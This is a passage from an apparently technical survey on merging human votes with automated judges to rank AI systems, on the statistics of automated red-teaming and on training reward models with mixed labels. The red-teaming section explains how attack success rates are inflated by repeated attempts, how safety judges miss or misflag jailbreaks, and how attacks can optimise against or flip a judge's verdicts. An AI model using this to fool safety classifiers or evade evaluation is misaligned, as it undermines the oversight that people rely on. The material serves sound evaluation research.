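The assumption most likely to cause harm is that the judges together respond to everything people care about. Suppose people also want the sources in an answer to exist, and neither judge checks them. The dose question and the travel article need no sources, so the votes on them stay the same. In the news summary, A invents its sources and B does not, which lowers A's true lead with people by 1.5 points, from 0.8 to −0.7. People then prefer A only 33% of the time, but the model still predicts 69%.

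More automated ratings would not help, because they contain no information about the missing factor. Human votes on the news summary would show that the model fits poorly, but the second stage could only change the weights on accuracy and style, which would distort them. The remedies are to add a judge that checks sources or to collect enough human labels for fine-tuning. Prediction-powered inference with a random human sample would still estimate the average win rate correctly.

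Something similar may happen with advertising in chat answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight automated judges predicted people's preferences less well than a single small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences. A majority vote is a crude way to combine eight judges, though, and fitted weights might have narrowed the gap.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, calculate when it pays to rely on what the judges have in common. Their method ranks N systems without modelling individual prompts. It describes the judges' scores by a consensus ranking plus a few patterns of disagreement, and assumes that people's scores are a weighted sum of d such patterns. The human votes then have to determine d numbers instead of N − 1. For n human comparisons, the expected loss in predictive accuracy, measured in log loss, is about

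(N − 1)/(2n) with human votes alone, and d/(2n) + Δ with the judges' patterns.

Δ is the loss caused by people's scores not quite fitting the patterns. Using the patterns is better as long as nΔ is below (N − 1 − d)/2. For 20 systems and the consensus ranking alone, that limit is 9. If Δ is 0.01, equivalent to predicting 57% where the truth is 50%, the judges help up to about 900 human comparisons and then do harm. The formula assumes the patterns are known exactly, so the real limit is somewhat lower when automated ratings are scarce.

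A developer won't know Δ, so Cai and colleagues fit human and automated comparisons together and choose the weight on the automated ones that best predicts each human vote when that vote is left out of the fit. They tested this on 20 systems from Arena's data with 21 judges. With all the automated verdicts, the method ranked the systems well even with so few human votes that a model fitted to those votes alone sometimes had no finite solution. With only 2,000 automated verdicts, adding human votes improved the version that kept adjusting the judges' patterns but hardly improved the version that froze them.

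### Results on images and text

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the tensor model on three sets of human labels, using ten factors each time.

| | Gecko | BigGen Bench | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Images from descriptions | Text graded with rubrics | Open chat |
| Prompts | about 1,000 | 695 | nearly 5,000 |
| Systems | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Human labels | about 18,000 comparisons | about 2,780 ratings | nearly 5,000 comparisons |
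| Automated judges | 8 | 15 | 24 |

The judges for Gecko and LMArena were all one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given different instructions. On LMArena, for example, the instructions had it judge as a fact-checker, a busy professional and a beginner. Half of the judges compared two answers, and the other half checked one answer at a time against a checklist. The 15 judges for BigGen Bench came from earlier studies and included GPT-4.1.

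The main test was predicting held-out human labels over 30 random splits of the data. One baseline was Bradley–Terry or its equivalent for ratings, which gives each system a single score. Another was a model with several factors fitted only to human labels. LMArena had a third baseline, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which represents each prompt using a language model trained for the purpose. The tensor model, with or without fine-tuning, generally had a lower prediction error than the baselines across the amounts of human data tried. On Gecko, the human-only factor model also did well once it had enough labels, which makes sense because Gecko has about 18 human labels per prompt. The judges' ratings therefore help most when there are few human labels per prompt.

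With 10% of the human labels (fewer than two per prompt on Gecko and fewer than one for every two prompts on BigGen Bench), the model could still separate systems within narrow categories. The image generators Imagen and SDXL tied on prompts that combine several objects, but Imagen was clearly worse on prompts about counting. These categories contained about ten prompts each. The order of the systems stayed roughly the same when the model used all the labels.

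Adding judges helped most when there were few to begin with. We would expect this if the judges share most of their errors, and on two of the three datasets they were the same model given different instructions.

The intervals are the weakest part of the method. They include the uncertainty in people's weights but treat the first-stage estimates as exact, on the grounds that developers can query automated judges as often as they like. That is reasonable for the systems' parameters, which are estimated from every prompt, but less convincing for the prompts' parameters. On LMArena, the ten numbers that describe each prompt are estimated from ratings of just two answers, and having the same judges rate those answers again soon stops adding information. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals can be too narrow when automated data are limited.

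This affects one of their more practical findings. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the LMArena prompts and estimated that Llama was better on about 8% of them and tied on about 24%. They conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on this 32% with no loss in performance. But they counted a tie whenever the interval for the difference included zero, which may only mean that there were too few data to detect a difference. With fewer human labels, the intervals would widen and the share of "ties" would grow. Most of these prompts also had no answer from either system.

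Maia Polo and colleagues list other limits. The low-rank assumption or the ordered logit may be wrong, a very small human sample may produce poor weights, and the judges may share a bias. When people only compare answers, the model also can't show that a system does better on one prompt than on another.

### Bridge: measuring what a judge gets wrong

The factors in the tensor model have no names, so a developer who learns that people put little weight on factor 7 still doesn't know what the judges are getting wrong. Bridge, which Maia Polo and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, works with features that have names. It keeps a single human score for each answer and models one judge's deviation from it:

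Z_judge = β · Z_people + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a measured feature, such as answer length, and its γ is how much the judge's score changes with that feature when the human score stays the same. For comparisons, Z and the X's are differences between two answers.

Neither score is observable, but Bridge can compute the judge's score, Z_judge, by reversing the ordered logit on the probabilities the judge gives to each rating. For judges that reason before answering, it estimates those probabilities by sampling 50 verdicts per item. Rearranging the equation then gives Z_people as (Z_judge − γ₁X₁ − γ₂X₂ − …)/β. Bridge fits an ordered logit to the human labels to estimate β, the γ's and people's cutoffs.

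The simplest use of Bridge is to recalibrate a judge without any features, which leaves only β and the cutoffs to estimate. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with six judges and 20 to 320 human labels on BigGen Bench and Arena's data. The corrected probabilities matched people's ratings better than the judges' original probabilities. Bridge also did at least as well as a standard logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and clearly better on BigGen Bench.

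To look for biases, they started with 47 features and merged those that were closely correlated. They tested whether each γ was zero by dividing the estimate by its standard error, and corrected for the number of tests. The table shows the features with a significant effect in Arena's data. A negative number means people valued the feature more than the judge did.

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Range over all six judges |
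|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −1.02 | −2.05 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.64 | −1.27 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
| Bold text | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.77 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 scores two answers equally and one is longer by one standard deviation of the length feature. If β is 1, people's score for the longer answer is 0.54 higher, so they prefer it 63% of the time. The length effect was negative for all six judges on both datasets, which contradicts the common view that automated judges overrate long answers.

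Another possible explanation is random error in the judge's scores, since Bridge assumes that they depend only on the human score and the measured features. Suppose longer answers are better on average, and a judge has no bias about length but often misjudges quality. Among answers to which it gives the same score, the longer ones will then tend to be better, and Bridge will estimate a bias against length. The same problem would make weak judges look more biased on every feature that people like. GPT-4.1-nano's estimates are three to four times as large as GPT-4.1's on all three features, which fits this explanation but could also mean that nano's scores are more spread out. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the estimates as associations, not causal effects.

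Their controlled tests don't settle the matter. In one, they subtracted a formatting feature from a judge's scores, and the estimated γ fell by exactly 1, but the algebra guarantees this result. In a more realistic test, they told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headings. The estimate was −1.0 (standard error 0.7) for headings and −3.1 for lists. Answers with headings often contain lists too, so the method detected a penalty for formatting but attributed most of it to lists instead of headings.

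Bias tests also need far more human labels than recalibration does. With half of the data, the tests detected 60% of the effects found with the full data on BigGen Bench and 46% on Arena, before any correction for multiple tests. A developer with 100 labels can use Bridge to improve a judge's probabilities but can't rely on it to find the judge's biases.

### Ranking a system that no person has judged

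A new system can have thousands of automated ratings before anyone has voted on it. The tensor model can estimate how people would rate it by combining the system's skills, estimated from the judges' ratings, with people's weights, already known from other systems. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this by removing all human labels for one system at a time. The predicted average scores and win rates were close to the true ones, and on Gecko and LMArena the model was usually right about whether the system won more often than it lost. With 18 systems across the three datasets, this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

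Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, address the same problem with a model close to Bridge. When judge m compares systems i and j, the log-odds that it prefers i are

c_m(θ_i − θ_j) + h_m(x_i, x_j),

where θ is a system's human score, c_m is the judge's sensitivity to it, and h_m is a bias that a neural network learns from features of the two answers. Old human votes determine the θ's of existing systems, old judge verdicts determine c and h, and the judges' verdicts on the new system then determine its θ. Unlike the tensor model, the method carries the errors of the earlier steps into the final interval. On Arena's data it predicted the scores and ranks of new systems more accurately than the methods Zhou and colleagues compared it with.

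The method assumes that each judge scores the new system as it scored the old ones, apart from differences in the measured features. Self-preference breaks this assumption if a judge favours its own maker's systems for reasons that the features don't capture. The old and new answers must also overlap in their features, so the method can't reliably correct a judge's verdict on a 5,000-word answer if every old answer was under 1,000 words.

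Zhou and colleagues also prove that some uncertainty remains however many verdicts the judges provide. As in the discrimination model, only human votes can fix the scale of the scores. If the old human votes determine it to within 10%, a new system with an estimated lead of 1 over an old one has an actual lead between 0.9 and 1.1. People therefore prefer it in 71% to 75% of comparisons, and more judge verdicts cannot narrow that range. For an estimated lead of 0.1, the same 10% is only 0.01, so extra verdicts remain useful for much longer when two systems are close.

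## Making automated red-team results usable

Automated red-teaming results are the hardest to merge with other judgements. Red-teamers choose prompts to cause failures, so the results describe ordinary use only after the reweighting covered earlier. A "success" may mean that only one of hundreds of attempts at the same harmful goal worked. An automated judge decides which attempts worked, often on text unlike anything its developers tested it on. A 60% success rate can therefore result from a dangerous system, many attempts per goal, or an inaccurate judge.

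### What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful when the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately estimates its own probability (measurement validity).

To define the probability that an attack succeeds, a red-teamer has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. The judge only approximates the definition of success, and the list of test prompts only approximates the set of harmful goals. Chouldechova and colleagues liken leaving the conditions unspecified to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

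They found a mismatch of this kind in a well-known paper, in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 responses for each goal and succeeded if the best of them did. The older method got one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

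Giving the older method as many attempts might have closed the gap or reversed it. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, 50 times each. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier survey of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The judges differed slightly, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but most of those methods apparently did no better than plain repetition.

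Counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works is legitimate, because real attackers can try again. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results. But both sides of a comparison have to use the same rule. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how dependable an attack is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts give a success rate of 97% under the "any" rule and 3% under the "every" rule.

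The goals may also be invalid. The survey's 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten prompts on political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. One clearly violated it, two clearly did not, and seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts may only show that the system answers reasonable questions. Comparing rates between topics is also risky, since nobody has checked that the prompts about crime are as hard to refuse as the prompts about hate speech.

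### From one attempt to many

If every attempt at a goal has the same chance q of getting a flag from the judge, and attempts are independent, then

P(at least one flag in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)^K.

This likelihood applies when a report records only whether an attack succeeded within K attempts. If the report also gives the number of flags, m, the likelihood is proportional to q^m (1 − q)^(K − m), which contains much more information. For ten goals that each got a flag within 100 attempts, the first formula gives the same likelihood whether the judge flagged one response per goal or 90.

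The chance q also varies between goals, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 1% of all attempts succeed. If every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, about 63% of goals will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If one goal in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, only 1% will. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in tests of two Llama 2 models. In most of the settings they tried, the success rate for single attempts stayed near 20%, while the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose considerably as more goals had some chance of success.

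Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. With parameters a and b, the probability of m flags in n attempts at a goal is

C(n, m) · B(m + a, n − m + b) / B(a, b),

where C(n, m) counts the possible orders and B is the beta function. The number of attempts can differ from goal to goal. With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average chance is again 1%, and 22% of goals succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

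The fitted curve can also predict the results of longer attacks. The share of goals not yet achieved shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where N is the number of attempts. If 60% have been achieved after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 80% will have been achieved after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 goals with three attacks, two target systems and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each goal's observed success rate as its true chance gave an average error of 12 points. That method treats a goal with no successes so far as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but will almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

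The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A single success rate therefore can't rank attacks, or systems under attack, for every number of attempts. The "true" rates in these tests were also based on the same judges' verdicts, so the predictions include any false positives.

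### How judge errors distort the rate

For single attempts, the formula from the first section applies. If α is the true success probability, the expected attack success rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, both with α = 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected rate is 46% for the system on which the judge has a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16, but 60% for the other, where those rates are 0.90 and 0.30. Checking a judge's overall accuracy on every system is therefore not enough, because false positives raise the expected rate and false negatives lower it.

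In practice, switching judges can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks, since some attacks make a system produce confused text that judges often mistake for compliance.

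Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the successful jailbreaks, and 83.5% of its flags were correct, so it overcounted them by about 17%. The other three judges, all general language models, caught between 6% and 65%. The one that caught 6% flagged less than a tenth as many successes as people did.

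Gao recommends correcting success rates for precision, the share of flags that are correct. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for successes the judge misses, so for the judge that caught 6%, it would lower a rate that was already far too low. The full correction multiplies the rate by precision and divides it by the share of true successes the judge catches, with both figures measured on responses like those in the test.

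Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If a system complies with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a flag on that attempt is q = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p), and the formula for K attempts uses q in place of p. The table assumes independent attempts, a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%.

| Attempts per goal | System that never complies: apparent success | System that complies 1% of the time: true success | Same system: apparent success |
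|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 94% |

With a judge that has a 2% false positive rate, a perfectly safe system shows an attack success rate of 87% after 100 attempts, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two systems from a true 63 points to an apparent 7. Such a judge would be excellent for single attempts, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether any of 100 attempts succeeded.

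The 87% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that a judge that misjudges an answer once tends to misjudge it again, and that other judges tend to make the same mistake. If all the false positives came from 2% of the goals, the safe system would show an attack success rate of 2% however many attempts it faced. The same false positive rate could therefore produce any attack success rate from 2% to 87%. To find out which end is closer, people have to check several responses to the same goal, not just one response to each of many goals. The misclassification correction from the earlier section also has to be applied to single attempts, because a judge's error rates on single responses do not apply to the best of 100.

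A red-team success that comes only after many attempts is more likely to be a false positive. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which concerns mathematical problems, gives the share of false positives among accepted answers as (1 − α) · ε/ρ, where α is the chance of a correct answer, ε is the checker's false positive rate, and ρ is the share of all answers that the checker accepts. If a red-team judge with ε at 2% first flags a response on the tenth attempt, ρ is roughly 1/10 and about a fifth of such flags are false. If the first flag comes on the fortieth attempt, about four fifths are false.

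### Judges under attack

The most detailed human check of judges on attacked systems is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). It took 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and with four kinds of attack. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. A response counted as harmful if it scored at or above the middle of the scale, even if its instructions would not have worked.

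People considered only 1,437 (22%) of the responses StrongREJECT flagged to be harmful, so nearly four out of five of its flags in this collection were false alarms. The paper swaps its two percentages and prints 78% for the harmful share.

Four other judges then assessed the same responses: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. To compare attacks and systems, the paper used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and up to 58% for Gemma 27B. Responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

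Changing the threshold for flagging a response would not have helped much. The paper reports that on Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

These numbers measure the judges only on responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. That sample leaves out the easy cases, mostly plain refusals, so the judges may do better than chance in general. For example, a judge might flag 1,000 of 100,000 responses, be right about 220 of them, and correctly pass the other 99,000. It would be right 99.2% of the time overall. On a sample of its own flags that was half harmful and half harmless, it would be right only half the time, because it had called every response in that sample harmful. The same effect lowers the score of any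 judge that resembles StrongREJECT. The data also can't provide a miss rate for StrongREJECT, because nobody labelled the responses it passed.

The low precision is still serious, because every reported success is a response the judge flagged. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In an example in the paper, it had the highest success rate before the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

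Agreement between judges did not imply correctness. On several of the 100 requests, the four judges were almost unanimous and consistently disagreed with people. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% overall to 17–30%. Shared errors are again a problem, and a majority vote is especially tempting here because human labels are unpleasant and expensive to collect.

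The paper suggests collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, five flags give a 71% chance that at least one is correct, and ten give 92%. But if something about the goal repeatedly causes the judge to make errors, ten flags may be little better than one, and having a person read a few flagged responses is more reliable. The paper also proposes keeping only the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain comes from testing the judges on easier requests, and the excluded ones may include the most important harms.

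An attack that uses a judge's scores to decide what to try next favors whatever raises the score, whether or not the response is harmful, so the judge's error rates on ordinary responses can be worthless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, humans did not find responses consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed. Gao also attacked the dedicated classifier directly and reversed 21 of 30 verdicts in which it had confidently and correctly flagged a response. The judge that produces the final result should therefore be different from the one that guided the attack, and its errors should be measured on that attack's output.

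### What to record

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of success were often ambiguous, and that a success rate often can't be corrected afterwards without detailed logs. A usable log needs at least the following.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, failed ones included, with its goal and full response | Counting flags per goal, and having people or a better judge assess the responses again |
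| The number of attempts K for each goal | Comparing systems at equal budgets |
| The stopping rule | Choosing the right likelihood |
| The judge's version, instructions, threshold and raw scores | Matching verdicts to measured error rates |
| Whether a judge's scores guided the attack, and which judge's | Spotting results that may exploit the judge |
| The target system's version and settings | Keeping results from different systems apart |
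| The attack method and the red-teamers' instructions | Knowing which failures the search could have found |

Many pipelines stop working on a goal at the first flag, which can bias estimates of the flag rate. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of a flag. Averaging the flag rates of individual goals gives about 26%, because goals flagged on the first or second attempt count as 100% or 50%. Dividing all flags by all attempts gives the correct 10%. If each attempt has probability q of a flag, the likelihood of a first flag on attempt m is (1 − q)^(m − 1) · q. This handles early stopping correctly as long as the log records m.

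If an attack learns from its earlier attempts, q changes during the run and none of these formulas holds. It is then safer to treat the whole run as one trial with a fixed budget and have people check whether the attack succeeded.

The attacker's instructions belong in the log because they affect the result almost as much as the choice of target model. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker 45 versions of its instructions and collected 20,812 usable responses from five target models. Typically, changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Both factors are rough because the study used only three types of harm and five targets. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared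 with 14.4% when they didn't. That difference may have other causes, because the 45 versions came from only five originals, and the original determined whether a version included examples.

### What can enter a shared model

Outcomes of single attempts can enter the model if people have measured the judge's error rates for each system. One suitable likelihood for an attempt at goal g on system i is

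P(flag) = FPR_i + (TPR_i − FPR_i) · σ(d_g − r_i),

where r_i is the system's resistance to attack and d_g is how easily the attack achieves the goal. This is the pass-or-fail formula from the joint model with the judge's errors added. The resistance r should be separate from the general preference score, for the reasons given earlier for keeping safety apart. All attempts at a goal share the same d_g, which prevents the model from treating 1,000 attempts at one goal as evidence about 1,000 goals. If each of 159 goals either always or never succeeds, for example, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, however many attempts each goal gets.

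The error rates can come from a check like the one in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They tested leading commercial systems with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Their judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content, and flagged the response only if all three scores were high enough. Red-team members labelled 600 responses, and the judge agreed with the final labels on 89% of them, far more often than the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

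| System | False positive rate (95% interval) | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% (1.8% to 11.2%) | 24.7% (16.8% to 34.8%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% (0.8% to 10.2%) | 23.0% (17.2% to 30.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% (0.6% to 7.0%) | unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% (0.0% to 3.7%) | unknown |

The judge's miss rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are unknown because the 100 responses from each contained no truly successful attacks. This problem is hard to avoid because safer systems provide fewer successful attacks with which to measure the miss rate. Using another system's miss rate assumes that the judge's rate is the same for both, so a cautious analyst would try a wide range of values.

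The rates for Gemini and Grok also need care because Timm and colleagues chose those responses so that about half were flagged. This distorts both error rates if flags were rarer in the full run. In the sample, 64 of Gemini's 68 flagged responses were true successes, as were 21 of its 104 unflagged ones. If the judge had flagged only 10% of all Gemini responses in that run, the true success rate would be 0.10 × 64/68 + 0.90 × 21/104, or about 28%. Putting the table's error rates into the misclassification correction would instead give about 8%. When responses are sampled by the judge's verdict, the analyst should weight the flagged and unflagged groups by their real shares before calculating error rates.

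Timm and colleagues also had people relabel the responses where the judge and the first label disagreed, which lowered the overall miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They did not recheck responses where the two agreed, so shared mistakes remained in the data. The lower figure probably understates the judge's miss rate somewhat.

Other red-team results can show only that a failure exists. These include a success rate without a log of attempts, a rate from a judge that nobody has checked on the system in question, and harmful responses picked because they were striking. If a person confirms that a response is harmful, it shows that the system can fail in that way, which is enough to justify a fix without a success rate. The response can also become a test case or, with the precautions in the next section, training data. But it should not enter the shared model as an ordinary loss for the system,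 because nobody knows how many attempts it took or whether a rival would have failed as well.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

A search that finds no successful attacks limits the success rate only for attempts like those it made. About 300 independent attempts without a success show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker still has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Showing that the chance of any success in 392 attempts is below 1% takes about 117,000 attempts at the same goal without a success, even with a perfect judge.

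How people search for attacks matters as much as how long they search. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each system, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They counted a combination as a success only if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random combinations succeeded, compared with 231 of the expert's. Someone who tried only 50 random combinations would have had a 40% chance of finding no successes, even though nearly half of the expert's combinations worked.

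No combination passed the test on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues say this does not guarantee security. With no successes in 1,000 random tries, the share of working combinations is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so some 300,000 could still work. The search also left out attacks that adapt to the system's responses, which can be more effective against well-defended systems.

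The judge may also have missed successes. If it missed 24% of them, it would flag about 73% of the requests for a combination that actually worked on 95%, just below the 75% needed for the combination to count. The miss rate for the two systems where the search found nothing is unknown and could have been higher or lower than 24%.

Feffer and colleagues add that a red-team exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". Testing whether a system will help with explosives provides no evidence about whether it will help with fraud. Evaluators can still enter a fruitless search into the shared model as failed attempts at particular goals with particular attacks. Those failures should raise the system's estimated resistance to those attacks and leave its resistance to everything else very uncertain.

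## Training one reward model on mixed labels

A ranking needs one score per system, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. It learns which features of a response tend to win approval, which makes a biased source more harmful than it would be in a ranking. If a judge prefers long answers, the bias moves a few systems up or down in a ranking. A reward model trained on the same verdicts learns the preference, applies it to every response it scores, and passes it on to any model trained on those scores.

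The usual loss for one comparison is −ln σ(d), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's. The simplest way to merge sources is to add up this loss over all pairs, whoever labelled them. The source with the most labels then dominates, as it does with pooled votes.

### What a 70% accurate label does to the network

Suppose an automated judge that matches people's preferences 70% of the time picks response A over response B. If the developer treats the verdict as certain, it pushes A's lead d upwards with a force of 1 − σ(d), which never quite reaches zero. A soft target of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B changes the loss to

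−0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln σ(−d),

and the push becomes 0.7 − σ(d). If the network has no opinion yet, σ(d) is 0.5, so the push falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At a lead of 0.85, the network already gives A a 70% chance and the push is zero. Beyond that, the label pulls A's lead back down.

Alternatively, the developer can multiply the ordinary loss by a weight, here 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, or use the flipping model from Crowd-BT, whose loss is −ln(0.7σ(d) + 0.3σ(−d)).

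| A's current lead | Certain label | Soft target | Weight of 0.4 | Flipping model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The three corrections agree when the responses are tied. They differ most when the network already strongly prefers B. The soft target still moves the network strongly towards A, while the flipping model treats the label as a probable mistake.

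The methods also lead to different scores in the long run. Suppose people prefer answers like A in 90% of similar pairs, and the judge is right 70% of the time. The judge then picks those answers in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs. A network that learns only from this judge will settle at 66% if the labels are treated as certain, and giving them all a constant weight doesn't change that. With soft targets it settles at 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 56%, because soft targets discount for the judge's errors a second time. The flipping model recovers the 90%, but only if the assumed accuracy is right. If the developer assumes 60%, the model can't predict that the judge picks A more than 60% of the time, so A's lead in score keeps growing as training tries to match the observed 66%.

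Soft targets fit better when several people judge the same pair and, say, seven out of ten choose A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on such disagreement instead of reducing it to a single winner.

Developers can set the weights in several ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting each annotator's loss by how consistently they answer when a question is repeated later, reworded or reordered. *SCAN* (2025), which concerns models that score the steps of a solution, adjusts labels from strong and weak models because a strong model rates the same step as more likely to lead to a correct answer than a weak model does. But a single weight per source can't remove a bias. If the judge's errors all favour the longer answer, the reward model will still learn to prefer longer answers, though more slowly.

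### Human labels last, separate outputs or separate models

Another option is to train on the judge's cheap labels first and human labels last, in the hope that the human labels will correct the judge's mistakes. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use a simplified linear model to show that this may not fully work. When there are too few human labels to determine every coefficient, the final stage makes the smallest change to the coefficients that fits those labels. Part of that change is to the coefficients of irrelevant features, and part of the judge's error remains.

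In their formula, n human labels leave roughly λ/(λ + n) of the original error in the coefficients, where λ is the total variance of the irrelevant features. If λ is 100, then 100 human labels leave about half the error, and adding more cheap labels doesn't reduce it. Real reward models are not linear, so the fraction means little for them, but they could well keep some error for the same reason.

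A developer can also give each label source its own output. A shared network turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of features φ(x, y), and source k's score is r_k = u_k · φ(x, y). Each source's labels train its own weights u_k and the shared features, so the judge's weights can capture its preference for longer responses without adding that preference to the human weights. After training, the developer uses the human output. The judge's labels still influence which features the network learns, and the human output may be imprecise if human labels are scarce.

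The last option is to train separate reward models and combine their scores. Bai et al. (2022), at Anthropic, instead trained a single preference model on comparisons of helpfulness and comparisons from human red-teaming. They reported a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a refusal is safe but unhelpful. Anthropic then replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's and kept human labels for helpfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes this step as the first use of AI feedback of this kind.

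For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used the safety score if the prompt was a known risk or that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This resembles the separate safety limit discussed earlier.

Developers now often supplement a learned preference model with other sources of reward. For Gemini 2.5, Google combined a reward model trained on human comparisons with a critic, a language model that grades responses against written rubrics. A developer can change a rubric without collecting new labels. Programs that check answers, such as unit tests for code, provide a third kind of reward.

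Labels in different forms can contradict one another even when they come from the same source. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had one model rate videos of robots and compare them in pairs, and 20% of the comparisons contradicted the ratings. They changed the ratings as little as possible to match the comparisons. If one video is rated 2 and another 3, but the comparisons rank the first higher, both get the average of 2.5, rounded to 3. This removes every contradiction but assumes the comparisons are always right. A joint likelihood like MAVRL's lets both kinds of label influence the score.

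### Results from mixing human and AI labels

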